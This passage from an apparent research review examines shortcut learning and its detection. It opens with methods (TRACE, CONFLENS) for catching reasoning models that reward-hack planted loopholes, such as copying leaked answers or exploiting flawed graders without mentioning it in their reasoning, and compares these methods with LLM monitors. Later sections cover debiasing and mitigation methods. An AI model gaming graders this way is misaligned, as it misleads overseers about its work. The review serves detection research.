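3. At each cut they add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once. In math they draw five answers per cut and record the share that earn the reward. In code they draw one program and record the share of tests it passes, or full reward if it exploits a flaw in the grading.
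4. They plot the reward against the share of the chain that the model was allowed to keep. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. They flag a response if its score exceeds the average score of the same model before the training began.

Here is an invented example with one response from each of two models. The area assumes straight lines between the points.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
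|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |

If the average before training was 0.35, TRACE would flag only the model that copies, even if both models wrote long, convincing solutions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reasoning length changed in much the same way whether or not a model was learning to cheat.

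TRACE needs the grader used in training, which in math usually means answer labels, but it doesn't need shortcut labels or a written version of the intended rule. Because it uses the grader with its flaws, it can also detect shortcuts that lead to wrong answers.

### Tests in math and code

Wang and colleagues trained small open models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one math version, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. In one coding version, the prompt contained the solution along with an instruction not to use it. In another, the grader rewarded any program containing the word "else".

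A response counted as hacking if it earned the reward but either the model failed when the hint was replaced with a false one, or the response failed under a grader without the flaw. In one problem, numbered 0, the model had to work out how many carrots a horse can earn by moving like a knight around a chessboard. It calculated an income of 128 carrots and a rent of 126, for a profit of 2. It then concluded that the most the horse can earn is 0, because the rent would always exceed the income. This answer matches the problem number, which the model never mentions in its reasoning.

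The alternative to TRACE was to have a larger language model, called a monitor, read the question and the response and judge whether the response was genuine. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for math and 32 billion for code. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with leaked answers throughout, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in math, and the monitor reached about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only about a quarter of the math training problems had leaked answers, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

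These monitors are weak by current standards, and Wang and colleagues found that larger monitors generally did better, so the gap may be smaller today. They also found that stronger models were harder to catch. The negative-number loophole is a slightly unfair test of reading a model's reasoning, since a model could reason correctly and then add a minus sign to the result. Someone who looked at a few hundred final answers would soon notice that nearly all were negative.

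### Recovering the loophole from the scores

TRACE scores can also help to find a loophole. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on a mixture of clean and leaky problems and sorted its responses into two groups by TRACE score alone. They then had a language model compare the groups, and it correctly identified the loophole, which was leaked answers in front of the questions. When they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

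This is weaker evidence of discovery than it appears. The grouping used no information about the loophole, but the prompt asking the language model to explain the groups included the tip that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning". Only problems from mathematical olympiads had leaked answers, so the groups probably also differed in style and difficulty. Without the tip, the language model might have named one of those differences. A fairer test would give it the two groups and ask only how they differ.

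### CONFLENS: confidence instead of reward

TRACE can't run without a grader. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, present CONFLENS, which replaces the reward with the model's confidence. They cut the chain after each reasoning step and force an answer as before, but they look only at the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of that answer. Their confidence score is the negative entropy of these probabilities:

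C = Σ p_i · ln p_i

C is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, and falls as the probability spreads out. If one token has 90% and another has 10%, C is −0.33. If ten tokens have 10% each, C is −2.30. The area under the curve of C is high when the model settles on an answer early, whether or not the answer is right. This score doesn't require answer labels, shortcut labels or a grader.

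Zhang and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. An open hint had the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. For a disguised hint, they trained the model on questions with the answer placed in front, without any explanation. For a biased reward, they trained it with a grader that also accepted any multiple of 5 in math, or any answer containing a "2" in code. The table shows how well five measures of confidence separate shortcut from faithful responses for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, measured by AUROC.

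| Measure of confidence | Math, open hint | Math, disguised hint | Math, biased reward | Code, open hint | Code, disguised hint | Code, biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.307 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.743 |
| Model's judgement of whether it will pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.135 | 0.261 | 0.572 |
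| Model's stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.588 | 0.540 |
| Negative entropy | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.773 |

The paper also gives a score of 0.928 for negative entropy with the biased math reward. The table lists 0.904 for a different model, Qwen3-4B, so one entry may have come from the wrong row, but both values are above 0.9.

The probability of the true answer works very well as a measure with a disguised hint, because the hint is the true answer and a model that copies it will favor it from the start. With the biased reward, a response counts as a shortcut only if its answer passes the biased grader and fails the real one, so the model tends to give the true answer a low probability throughout. As a result, the measure ranks nearly all pairs the wrong way round. Anyone who had the true answers could detect these shortcuts by checking the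 final answer. Negative entropy avoids the reversal because it doesn't depend on which answer the model has settled on.

All the measures do worse in code, where negative entropy scores between 0.637 and 0.774. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the length of code answers. The first token of a long answer, which might be only an opening bracket, gives little information about the rest. The same weakness could affect math if a model writes numbers digit by digit, because it could be sure of the first digit and unsure of the others.

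### How far to trust the comparison with TRACE

Zhang and colleagues report that CONFLENS matches TRACE in math, beats it in code and runs about 15 times faster. The speedup is plausible, since CONFLENS needs one set of probabilities per cut, while their version of TRACE samples eight answers. The accuracy comparison is less certain because TRACE's three AUROC values for Qwen2.5-3B in math (0.702, 0.923 and 0.941) are identical to those for agreement among sampled answers. The two methods measure different things, so this is probably a copying error.

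The comparison with a GPT-4o monitor is also hard to interpret. The monitor had F1 scores of about 0.6 in math and between 0.2 and 0.6 in code. But its task was to judge whether a response depends on information that was not in the question, and the printed prompt includes only the response, so GPT-4o could hardly detect a leaked answer without seeing either the question or the leak.

CONFLENS computes its confidence score without labels, but choosing the cutoff for flagging responses requires examples already labeled as shortcut or faithful. Its F1 scores depend on this cutoff, which was chosen to give the best result on validation data. Both methods also did worse on versions of the model from early in training, when it used the shortcut only some of the time.

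### Easy questions

TRACE and CONFLENS both assume that a shortcut is easier than the task, and that early commitment to an answer is therefore a sign of a shortcut. But on easy questions, a model can commit early without using a shortcut.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its internal activations at each point in the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step and never fell below that. On one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four choices three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On harder questions from GPQA, the probe's confidence rose gradually along with the written argument.

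Nobody had planted a shortcut in these questions. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses use a shortcut, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 41% of the honest ones, the rate at which R1 was confident from the start. Out of 1,000 responses it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 390, so only about one flag in ten would be right. (Some of the 215 responses may have used shortcuts too, since models can beat chance on MMLU from the choices alone. The probe can't show which.)

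Models can commit to an answer early even when the task is harder than easy recall. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found across several model families that an answer often becomes stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on harder benchmarks, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning comes after the answer has changed for the last time. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step. These results are compatible, because an answer can be missing at the start and still settle long before the end. Together, they make it difficult to say how early an answer must settle to suggest a shortcut.

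Comparing each response with others on equally hard questions would help, though this requires measuring difficulty for that particular model. The DECOY probe, which was meant to predict when irrelevant details would affect a model, may also have detected mostly difficulty.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that models can commit early to a shortcut answer even when no hint has been planted. It describes an open model that commits early because of surface features of the task, then keeps its answer even when its reasoning mentions the decisive fact. An early-commitment score should detect this kind of natural shortcut, but the evidence comes from only one model.

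### Memorized answers and slow shortcuts

A model that has memorized an answer will also commit to it early. Remembering the answer is the intended rule when the question asks for the capital of France, but it defeats the purpose of a mathematical reasoning test when the question is a published competition problem. The curve could look the same in both cases, so the user has to decide which one applies.

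The opposite error occurs when a shortcut takes as much work as the task. Wang and colleagues made their leaked answers harder to use, for example by replacing 12 with 3×3 + 3. A 7-billion-parameter model took longer to learn to exploit these hints, but still reached almost the full reward when the hint required three steps of calculation. The model would then have the answer only after working out the hint, so its TRACE curve should look more like that of a model that solves the task without a shortcut.

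Reading the reasoning works better than timing for hints of this kind. The model has to write out the calculation, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor caught it. This agrees with Dhoot and colleagues' findings on hints that require computation. Each method can therefore detect some shortcut use that the other misses.

Some slow shortcuts could escape both early-answer tests, which cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer, and a reading of the reasoning itself. For example, a model may spend a page ruling out answer choices because they look like typical wrong answers. It can't give the answer early, and the text may resemble ordinary reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the model to wrap up its reasoning at each cut, instead of answering at once, and measuring how quickly it can finish. They have not tested this, and it would help only if the shortcut is still quicker than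 actually solving the problem.

### The clean starting model and the labels

TRACE's threshold assumes that the model did not use the shortcut before training. If it did, its average score was already high, and later shortcut use will look normal. GPT-5.5's behavior with planted hints shows that a finished model can follow a hint without special training on it. Outsiders who test a commercial model also have no earlier version to compare it with.

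Training can also raise the score without any shortcut use, if the model learns to keep writing after it has settled on an answer. Wang and colleagues propose comparing the trained and untrained models on questions known to have no loophole. That would correct for longer reasoning, but it is hard to know which questions lack the loophole if nobody has identified it.

The labels used to score the methods also have limits. Both papers use planted shortcuts, which are usually easier to detect than natural ones. For hints, Zhang and colleagues label a response a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. One of their examples asks how many of 93 students take only a math class, given that 70 take math, 54 take a foreign language and everyone takes at least one. With the hint, the model correctly calculated that 31 students take both, which leaves 39. Without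 it, the model calculated 39 again but then changed its answer to 28 because of what it called typical options. The rule therefore labels the response with the hint a shortcut, even though its calculation was correct.

This shows that the training had made the model unreliable without the hint, but not that the model got 39 from the hint in the first response, where the reasoning is sound. The test can also miss copying, because a model that could solve a problem unaided might still copy the hint when it is there. Removing the hint gives good evidence of whether the model relies on it for the correct answer, but doesn't show how the model reached a particular answer.

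### Letting people judge a model's internal features

Another approach is to examine what a model computes and ask a person which parts are relevant. Marks and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier trained on short biographies of male professors and female nurses. Classifying by profession and classifying by gender fit every label equally well, so the labels could not distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut.

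Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to something recognizable. The researchers found 67 features that mattered for the classifier's decisions. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They switched off those 55 and, in a further version, also retrained the classifier.

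The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 62.9% |
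| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Choosing the features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of gender labels. SHIFT uses answer labels but no shortcut labels; the gender labels served only for comparison and testing. The intended rule comes entirely from the people who judge the features. If they had wanted a gender classifier, they could have started with the same biographies, labels and 67 features and removed the profession features instead.

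This makes SHIFT useful when people know the rule well enough to recognize an irrelevant feature but cannot supply examples that separate that feature from the intended one. It is less useful when the rule is in dispute. For example, a feature that responds to descriptions of caring for others could reflect what nurses do or a stereotype about women, so two careful judges could disagree about whether to keep it.

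The biographies were also an easy test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the text before training gives 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Switching off only ten features that represent individual words, at the start of the model, achieved most of SHIFT's improvement. So it is unclear whether people could do as well if the shortcut did not depend on a few obvious words.

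Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem. SHIFT could in principle reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, because the judges look at every important feature. The experiment did not test this, since Marks and colleagues had built the gender shortcut into the data.

Later work has partly automated the judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a language model selects the features unrelated to the desired concept. A person still has to name that concept, which supplies part of the intended rule. *SAEBench* (2025) selects the features with a probe, which avoids the cost and possible bias of a language model as judge. But training the probe requires labels for the shortcut, so a good score doesn't show that anyone could have recognized the shortcut without them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting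 Large Language Models* (2026) finds the important features in a different way and reports results comparable to SHIFT's, again on the biographies.

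## What a better score after mitigation shows

The biography classifier's worst-group accuracy rose sharply after its gender features were removed. Researchers usually judge a mitigation method by this kind of rise, measured on test items where the cue misleads. The score can rise for several reasons, and in some cases the model still uses the shortcut.

### Four kinds of mitigation

Serrano and colleagues tried rebalancing by reweighting training examples. Rebalancing needs both answer labels and shortcut labels. A computer can supply the shortcut labels if the cue is a word or the length of the text.

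Another kind gives less weight to examples that a model can solve from the cue alone. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, use the predictions of a cue-only model to adjust how much the main model learns from each example. In the version called product of experts, training multiplies the main model's probability p for each label k by the cue-only model's probability b, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

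combined probability of label k = p_k · b_k / Σ_j p_j · b_j

Suppose the hypothesis contains "never", and the cue-only model gives contradiction 90% and the other two labels 5% each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction is also 90% contradiction. If contradiction is the right label, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and the example changes the main model little. If the right label is neutral, the loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and the example changes the main model much more. After training, the main model makes predictions without the cue-only model.

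A drawback of the method, described in *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), is that the main model also learns less from examples that can be solved using the cue. The method needs answer labels and a known cue to build the cue-only model. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) presents a method that doesn't require naming the cue. Methods of this sort often assume that a weak model will learn the shortcuts first.

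Last-layer retraining refits only the last layer of a classifier and keeps the rest of the network fixed. In a classifier like BERT, the earlier layers turn a text into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into a score for each label. Researchers refit the last layer on data with equally many examples of each combination of cue and label. This method needs the same labels as rebalancing, and it assumes that the fixed layers already compute what the intended rule requires.

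The fourth kind adds edited examples to the training data, so that the same wording appears with different labels. Someone has to know the correct answer to each edit. (Averaging over edited versions at test time, as Matton and colleagues do, changes the predictions without any training.)

### How a score can rise without learning

On a two-label test where a cue points to the right answer in one half and the wrong answer in the other, a model that always follows the cue scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. A model that guesses at random scores 50% on both. Switching from the cue to guessing therefore raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 50%, although the model has learned nothing. Likewise, a model that answers "not entailed" to every example scores 100% on the half of HANS where word overlap points to the wrong answer.

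The average over the two halves is 50% in all three cases, so it is harder to fool. Suppose a model applies the intended rule to a share r of the items, follows the cue on a share q, and guesses on the rest. Let A be its accuracy where the cue is right and D its accuracy where the cue misleads. Then

A = r + q + (1 − r − q)/2

D = r + (1 − r − q)/2

and therefore

r = A + D − 1

q = A − D

If q is negative, the model tends to answer against the cue. This description greatly simplifies a real model, and r includes anything that separates the two answers, even a second shortcut. But it shows why a score on the misleading half means little by itself.

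A higher score after mitigation can have at least five causes:

- The model relies less on the cue and makes better use of the rest of the text.
- It has learned to treat the cue as a sign of the opposite answer.
- It has switched to another shortcut that happens to work on the test.
- The method is a general form of regularization, meaning that it makes the model fit its training data less closely, whatever the cue.
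- The researchers chose the method or its settings by looking at the test.

Product of experts can reverse a cue by accident. Suppose that 60% of pairs with high overlap are entailed, but the cue-only model overconfidently predicts 90%. Its odds are 9 to 1, and the true odds are 1.5 to 1. For the product to match the data, the main model has to supply odds of 1.5/9, or 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. When the main model is used alone, it will tend to label pairs with high overlap "not entailed", which would look like progress on the misleading half of HANS.

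### What happened when UNMASK's cues guided mitigation

Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues UNMASK had found to test several kinds of mitigation, with three training runs for each. They used the cues' code to produce the shortcut labels. On HANS, the best method for BERT was product of experts with extra reweighting of the groups. It raised accuracy by 12.58 points to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%, and lowered the MNLI score by at most 1.2 points.

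The next table splits the HANS results into the two halves and gives the values calculated with the formulas above. LEACE erases directions associated with the cues from a model's activations.

| Model and method | Overlap misleads (D) | Overlap is right (A) | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 4.8% | 94.0% |
| BERT, product of experts with reweighting | 36.5% | 93.5% | 30.0% | 57.0% |
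| BERT, LEACE | 40.1% | 72.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 50.5% | 98.5% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts with reweighting | 61.7% | 95.4% | 57.1% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa, LEACE | 72.4% | 59.0% | 31.4% | −13.4% |

(Except for LEACE, the values of A follow from the published averages and the equal size of the halves. They don't fit the paper's statement that A stays above 97% for every method but LEACE.)

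Guessing or a constant answer can't explain BERT's gain from product of experts, because r rises by 25 points. LEACE gives RoBERTa the best score in the table on misleading pairs but makes it worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa with ordinary training beats BERT with any of the mitigation methods. Du and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in earlier work, where mitigated versions of BERT stayed below 70% on HANS, and asked what the mitigation algorithms had accomplished.

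It is also unclear how much of BERT's gain came from targeting word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava ran plain product of experts with a list of the ten single words most associated with a label. Such a list can't represent overlap between two sentences, yet HANS accuracy still rose from 52.4% to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK's cues. So about 8 of the 11 points were gained without targeting overlap. The comparison is rough because they trained only once with the word list, and results vary a lot between runs.

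### Errors that move between groups

The ranking of the methods reversed on CivilComments, where each of the 16 groups combines one of two labels with one of eight identities. Last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while product of experts with reweighting reached only 64.7%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1%, slightly less than last-layer retraining, using hand-labelled groups.

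On MNLI, last-layer retraining lowered BERT's accuracy on the worst of the groups defined by label and negation from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining one layer can't correct patterns spread over three labels, whereas identity words mostly push predictions towards the single label "toxic".

Part of the gain on CivilComments may come from a change in how readily the classifier labels comments toxic. Most comments are harmless, so an ordinary classifier can do well overall while missing many toxic ones, and its worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. Suppose it gets 60% of those right and 95% of the harmless comments about Christians. Lowering the cutoff for "toxic" might change these figures to 75% and 80%. The worst score would rise by 15 points even though the classifier still ranks the comments in the same order. A run that balanced only the labels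 would show how much of the gain this explains, but the paper doesn't include one.

The results for plain product of experts look very much like such a redistribution. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 66.0%, but the average over the 16 groups barely changed, from 77.67% to 77.64%, because losses on other groups offset the improvement on the worst ones.

With product of experts, UNMASK's cues also led to fewer errors on harmless comments than simpler ways of finding cues did, by up to 6.1 points. They led to more errors on toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Both differences held for all eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that their cues suppress the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. Raising the cutoff for labeling any comment toxic would produce the same pattern. Comments that mention no identity could help distinguish the two explanations, because only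 a higher cutoff would change the errors on them. Either way, someone has to decide whether removing fewer innocent comments by or about a group is worth missing more abuse directed at it.

### Accuracy and measured reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava kept GPT-4o's edited texts out of the training data, so they could use them afterwards to measure how far BERT's reliance had fallen. The table sets this beside accuracy. (The paper doesn't name the dataset for the reliance figures, but the methods match its NLI experiments.)

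| Training of BERT | Fall in measured reliance | HANS accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| Last layer retrained | 62% | No gain | 37.9% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 62% | 56.8% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 52% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | Not measured | 65.0% | 73.2% |

Nobody measured how the method with the highest HANS score affected reliance. Among the other methods, larger reductions in reliance did not go with higher accuracy. The figure for product of experts is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. But the two retraining methods reduced reliance by the same amount, and one scored 31 points higher than the other on the worst group.

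One possible reason is that UNMASK measures reliance as a change in probability, which shrinks when a model becomes less confident. Suppose adding a cue moves the log-odds of a label from 0 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to 73%. If retraining halves all the model's log-odds, the same cue raises the probability only to 62%. Measured reliance falls by about half, even though every answer stays the same. A model that guessed at random would have a measured reliance of zero. Measuring the cue's effect on log-odds relative to that of legitimate evidence would help to distinguish weaker reliance on the cue from lower confidence overall.

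None of these methods removed the cues' influence either. The nine cues that UNMASK confirmed for BERT had an average effect of about 10 points. A 62% fall would leave nearly 4 points, still above the 3-point threshold for calling a cue exploited.

### Gains from irrelevant instructions

The clearest demonstrations that a score can improve for the wrong reason come from 2020 work on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Models often guessed from the question alone, because most questions of the form "Is there a ...?" had the answer "yes". A test called VQA-CP therefore makes the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

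Two methods, HINT and SCR, were designed to solve this by training models to respond more to the parts of a picture that people had marked as relevant. Both improved accuracy on VQA-CP by about 8 to 10 points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with irrelevant or random parts marked instead. HINT scored 48.2% with relevant parts, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones, compared with 40.1% for the original model. SCR scored 49.1% or 49.2% in every version.

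Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization. The original model got 84.0% of its training questions right, and every version of HINT and SCR lowered that figure, most of them by 8 points or more. To test the idea, they dropped the pictures' markings and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying the penalty to 1% of the data was enough to reach 48.9%.

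The relevant markings had some effect on which regions the models relied on. But even with them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions in only 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such experiments give these methods little chance to work. In its tests on another dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the necessary visual information, because the object-detection software had missed or mislabelled some objects. These gaps could explain why relevant markings helped so little, but they don't change the finding that irrelevant ones helped just as much.

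### Tuning to a known change

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) describe another weakness of VQA-CP in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Answers that are common in training are roughly the ones that are rare in the test. Suppose that 90% of the answers to one type of question are "yes" in training and 10% in the test. A program that ignores the picture and the wording, and says "no" 90% of the time, will get 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the test right.

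Teney and colleagues wrote such a program. It picked answers at random, giving higher probability to those that were rarer in the training data. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 73% for the best published method they listed. On questions with more varied answers, the program scored almost zero.

Researchers can exploit this reversal without intending to. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many of them chose their settings by the test score, which favors settings that fit the reversal. They also measured ordinary accuracy on a separate copy of the model, trained on more balanced data, and the damage hardly shows there. A simple method that Teney and colleagues built to illustrate the problem raised the test score from 38.8% to 55.4%. The same model's accuracy on data like its training data fell from 64.7% to 54.2%, but the accuracy of a retrained copy fell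 only from 59.9% to 57.2%.

With a milder setting, the method gained 2.0 points on the questions with varied answers and lost 2.3 on ordinary data. Teney and colleagues think the gain may be a real improvement in generalization that did not show up in the overall score.

Tuning can be much subtler than this. In their main CivilComments results, Ravuru and Srivastava use nine cues for BERT and all ten for RoBERTa, in each case the list that did better on the test data. This is the same kind of selection, although it hardly matters here because it added only 1.2 points for BERT and 0.2 for RoBERTa.

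### One shortcut in place of another

Most mitigation targets one particular cue, but training data usually contain several. In a 2023 study of image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that mitigating one shortcut amplified others. Song and colleagues list interactions between shortcuts as an open problem for language models, and note that the problem is harder when some of the shortcuts are unknown.

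Mitigation can lower a model's accuracy on a group of examples even if the model relies on the remaining cue as much as before. Suppose a model adds up evidence and answers correctly when the total is positive. The intended evidence contributes 2, cue A contributes 3 when it is right and −3 when it misleads, and cue B contributes 2.5 or −2.5 in the same way.

| Examples | Original model | Without A | Without A or B |
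|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only A misleads | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only B misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Removing shortcut A makes the model fail on examples where only shortcut B misleads, because A had been compensating for B. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal this, since it is 0% before and after the removal. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves for a simple linear model that mitigating more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower accuracy for individual groups. The same pattern appeared in simulations and in networks trained on images.

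Alavi also studies what happens when an automatic check accepts a faulty edit, one that changes the correct answer but keeps the old label. Training on such edits teaches the model to ignore legitimate evidence. In the linear model, the share of faulty edits has to stay below a limit, and in an extreme case with noiseless data, a single one can make the model ignore that evidence completely. Real training is probably less sensitive to faulty edits, but Qwen3-32B accepted about 6 faulty edits in 100.

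A model may also rely more on one cue after mitigation reduces its use of another. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the label. On pictures with misleading cues, the classifiers trained with predictive backgrounds did worst, those trained with predictive watermarks did best, and those trained with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut could push a model back towards a strong one. The classifiers learned from different data, so the experiment doesn't show that a single model switches cues after mitigation.

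A model trained on MNLI could switch from relying on overlap to relying on negation. Few training pairs contradict the overlap rule, and a rule about negation could account for about half of them. Giving more weight to all the pairs that contradict the overlap rule would discourage reliance on overlap but reward reliance on negation.

### Tests made by the same pipeline as the training data

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes trained a small model on SNLI pairs that GPT-5-mini had edited. Each edit kept the hypothesis but rewrote the premise so that the label changed. The main measure was consistency, the share of pairs where the model gets both the original and its edited version right. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

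The same model wrote both the training edits and the test edits, the same two models checked them, and the same method chose the word pairs to target. The only other test used ordinary SNLI data, which contains the original shortcuts.

The pipeline could therefore have added a new shortcut. "Nobody is" goes with contradiction in the original data and with entailment in the edited versions. If GPT-5-mini's premises have a recognizable style, a model could learn to give the usual label for an ordinary premise and the opposite label for an edited one. No edited pair is neutral, so the style would also rule out that label. Nothing shows that the model did this. Testing it on the SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers edited by hand would help settle whether it did.

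Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested misinformation detectors on 16 datasets. They used Llama 3 to rewrite the texts so that a cue such as tone went with one label in training and the other in the test. To mitigate this, they had a language model paraphrase the texts, summarize them or make them neutral before both training and testing. The table gives BERT's average accuracy, with the best of the three rewriting methods for each cue. Its average accuracy without planted cues was 78.1%.

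| Planted cue | No mitigation | Best rewriting method |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of general rewriting | 17.3% | 44.1% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 40.0% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but this figure is so large because the score, for another detector, started close to zero (it rose from 6.8% to 63.9%). Two of the scores in the last column are still below 50%, which suggests the detector still followed the cue. Rewriting slightly lowered accuracy for age and gender, which Llama 3 seldom managed to convey.

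The rewriting also changes the texts, so a better score doesn't show that the detector would ignore the cue in a text that still has it. This may not matter in practice if every text goes through the rewriter.

Mistral's accuracy was only 53.9% to begin with, and it stayed between 51.9% and 54.5% whatever the planted cue. Random guessing would have been just as stable, so this result is weak evidence for Wan and colleagues' description of prompted language models as robust to these shortcuts.

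### When the cause of a gain matters

Someone who runs a moderation service may not care why a score went up. If the test uses real comments like those the service will receive, and the filter now makes fewer mistakes on its worst group, users benefit whatever the cause. Teney and colleagues also start from the premise that a system's practical value depends heavily on how well it handles data beyond its training set.

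This is a good defence of the gains on CivilComments, provided the losses in other groups are acceptable. It is much weaker for HANS, since nobody needs a model to classify sentences built from 30 templates. HANS is useful only as evidence of how a model handles other sentences, and what a gain on HANS shows about that depends on what caused it.

The cause of a better score also matters when the data change again, because a model that has learned to reverse a cue will do well only while the cue remains misleading. Teney and colleagues recommend testing at several strengths of association between cue and label, from data like the training set to a full reversal. A model that no longer uses the cue should have about the same accuracy at every strength, well above chance, while one that reverses the cue will do worst where the cue is right.

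Measuring reliance directly requires edits that were not used in training, preferably from a different editor. The edits should cover other known cues as well as the target, in case the model has switched to one of them. If the cue is sometimes necessary, as "not" is, researchers also need sensitivity tests.

Shrestha and colleagues' control runs the same mitigation with a random or irrelevant cue, which takes little effort and can be done with nearly any method. If the score rises as much, the gain did not come from targeting the cue. The single-word list in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment was a partial control of this kind, and it accounted for most of the gain on HANS.

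Together, these results could show that a named cue no longer affects a model's answers on the kinds of input that researchers tested, but not that the model has lost the information about that cue. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that stronger debiasing left more of the bias encoded in a model's activations.

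## Whether a shortcut can be removed from inside a model

A model can hold information about a cue without using it. An NLI model *encodes* the cue "not" if someone can tell from its activations whether the hypothesis contains the word. It *uses* the cue if its answer depends on that information. This use is a shortcut only when it goes beyond what the intended rule allows, as when the model answers "contradiction" because of "not" even though the rest of the sentence calls for another answer. Mendelson and Belinkov were measuring encoding when they found more bias in the activations of debiased models.

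### How easily a probe can read a cue

Researchers test whether a model encodes a shortcut cue by training a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a text contains it. Training the probe requires texts labeled for the cue, and a program can do this labeling for negation or word overlap. It doesn't require labels for the correct answers or knowledge of the intended rule.

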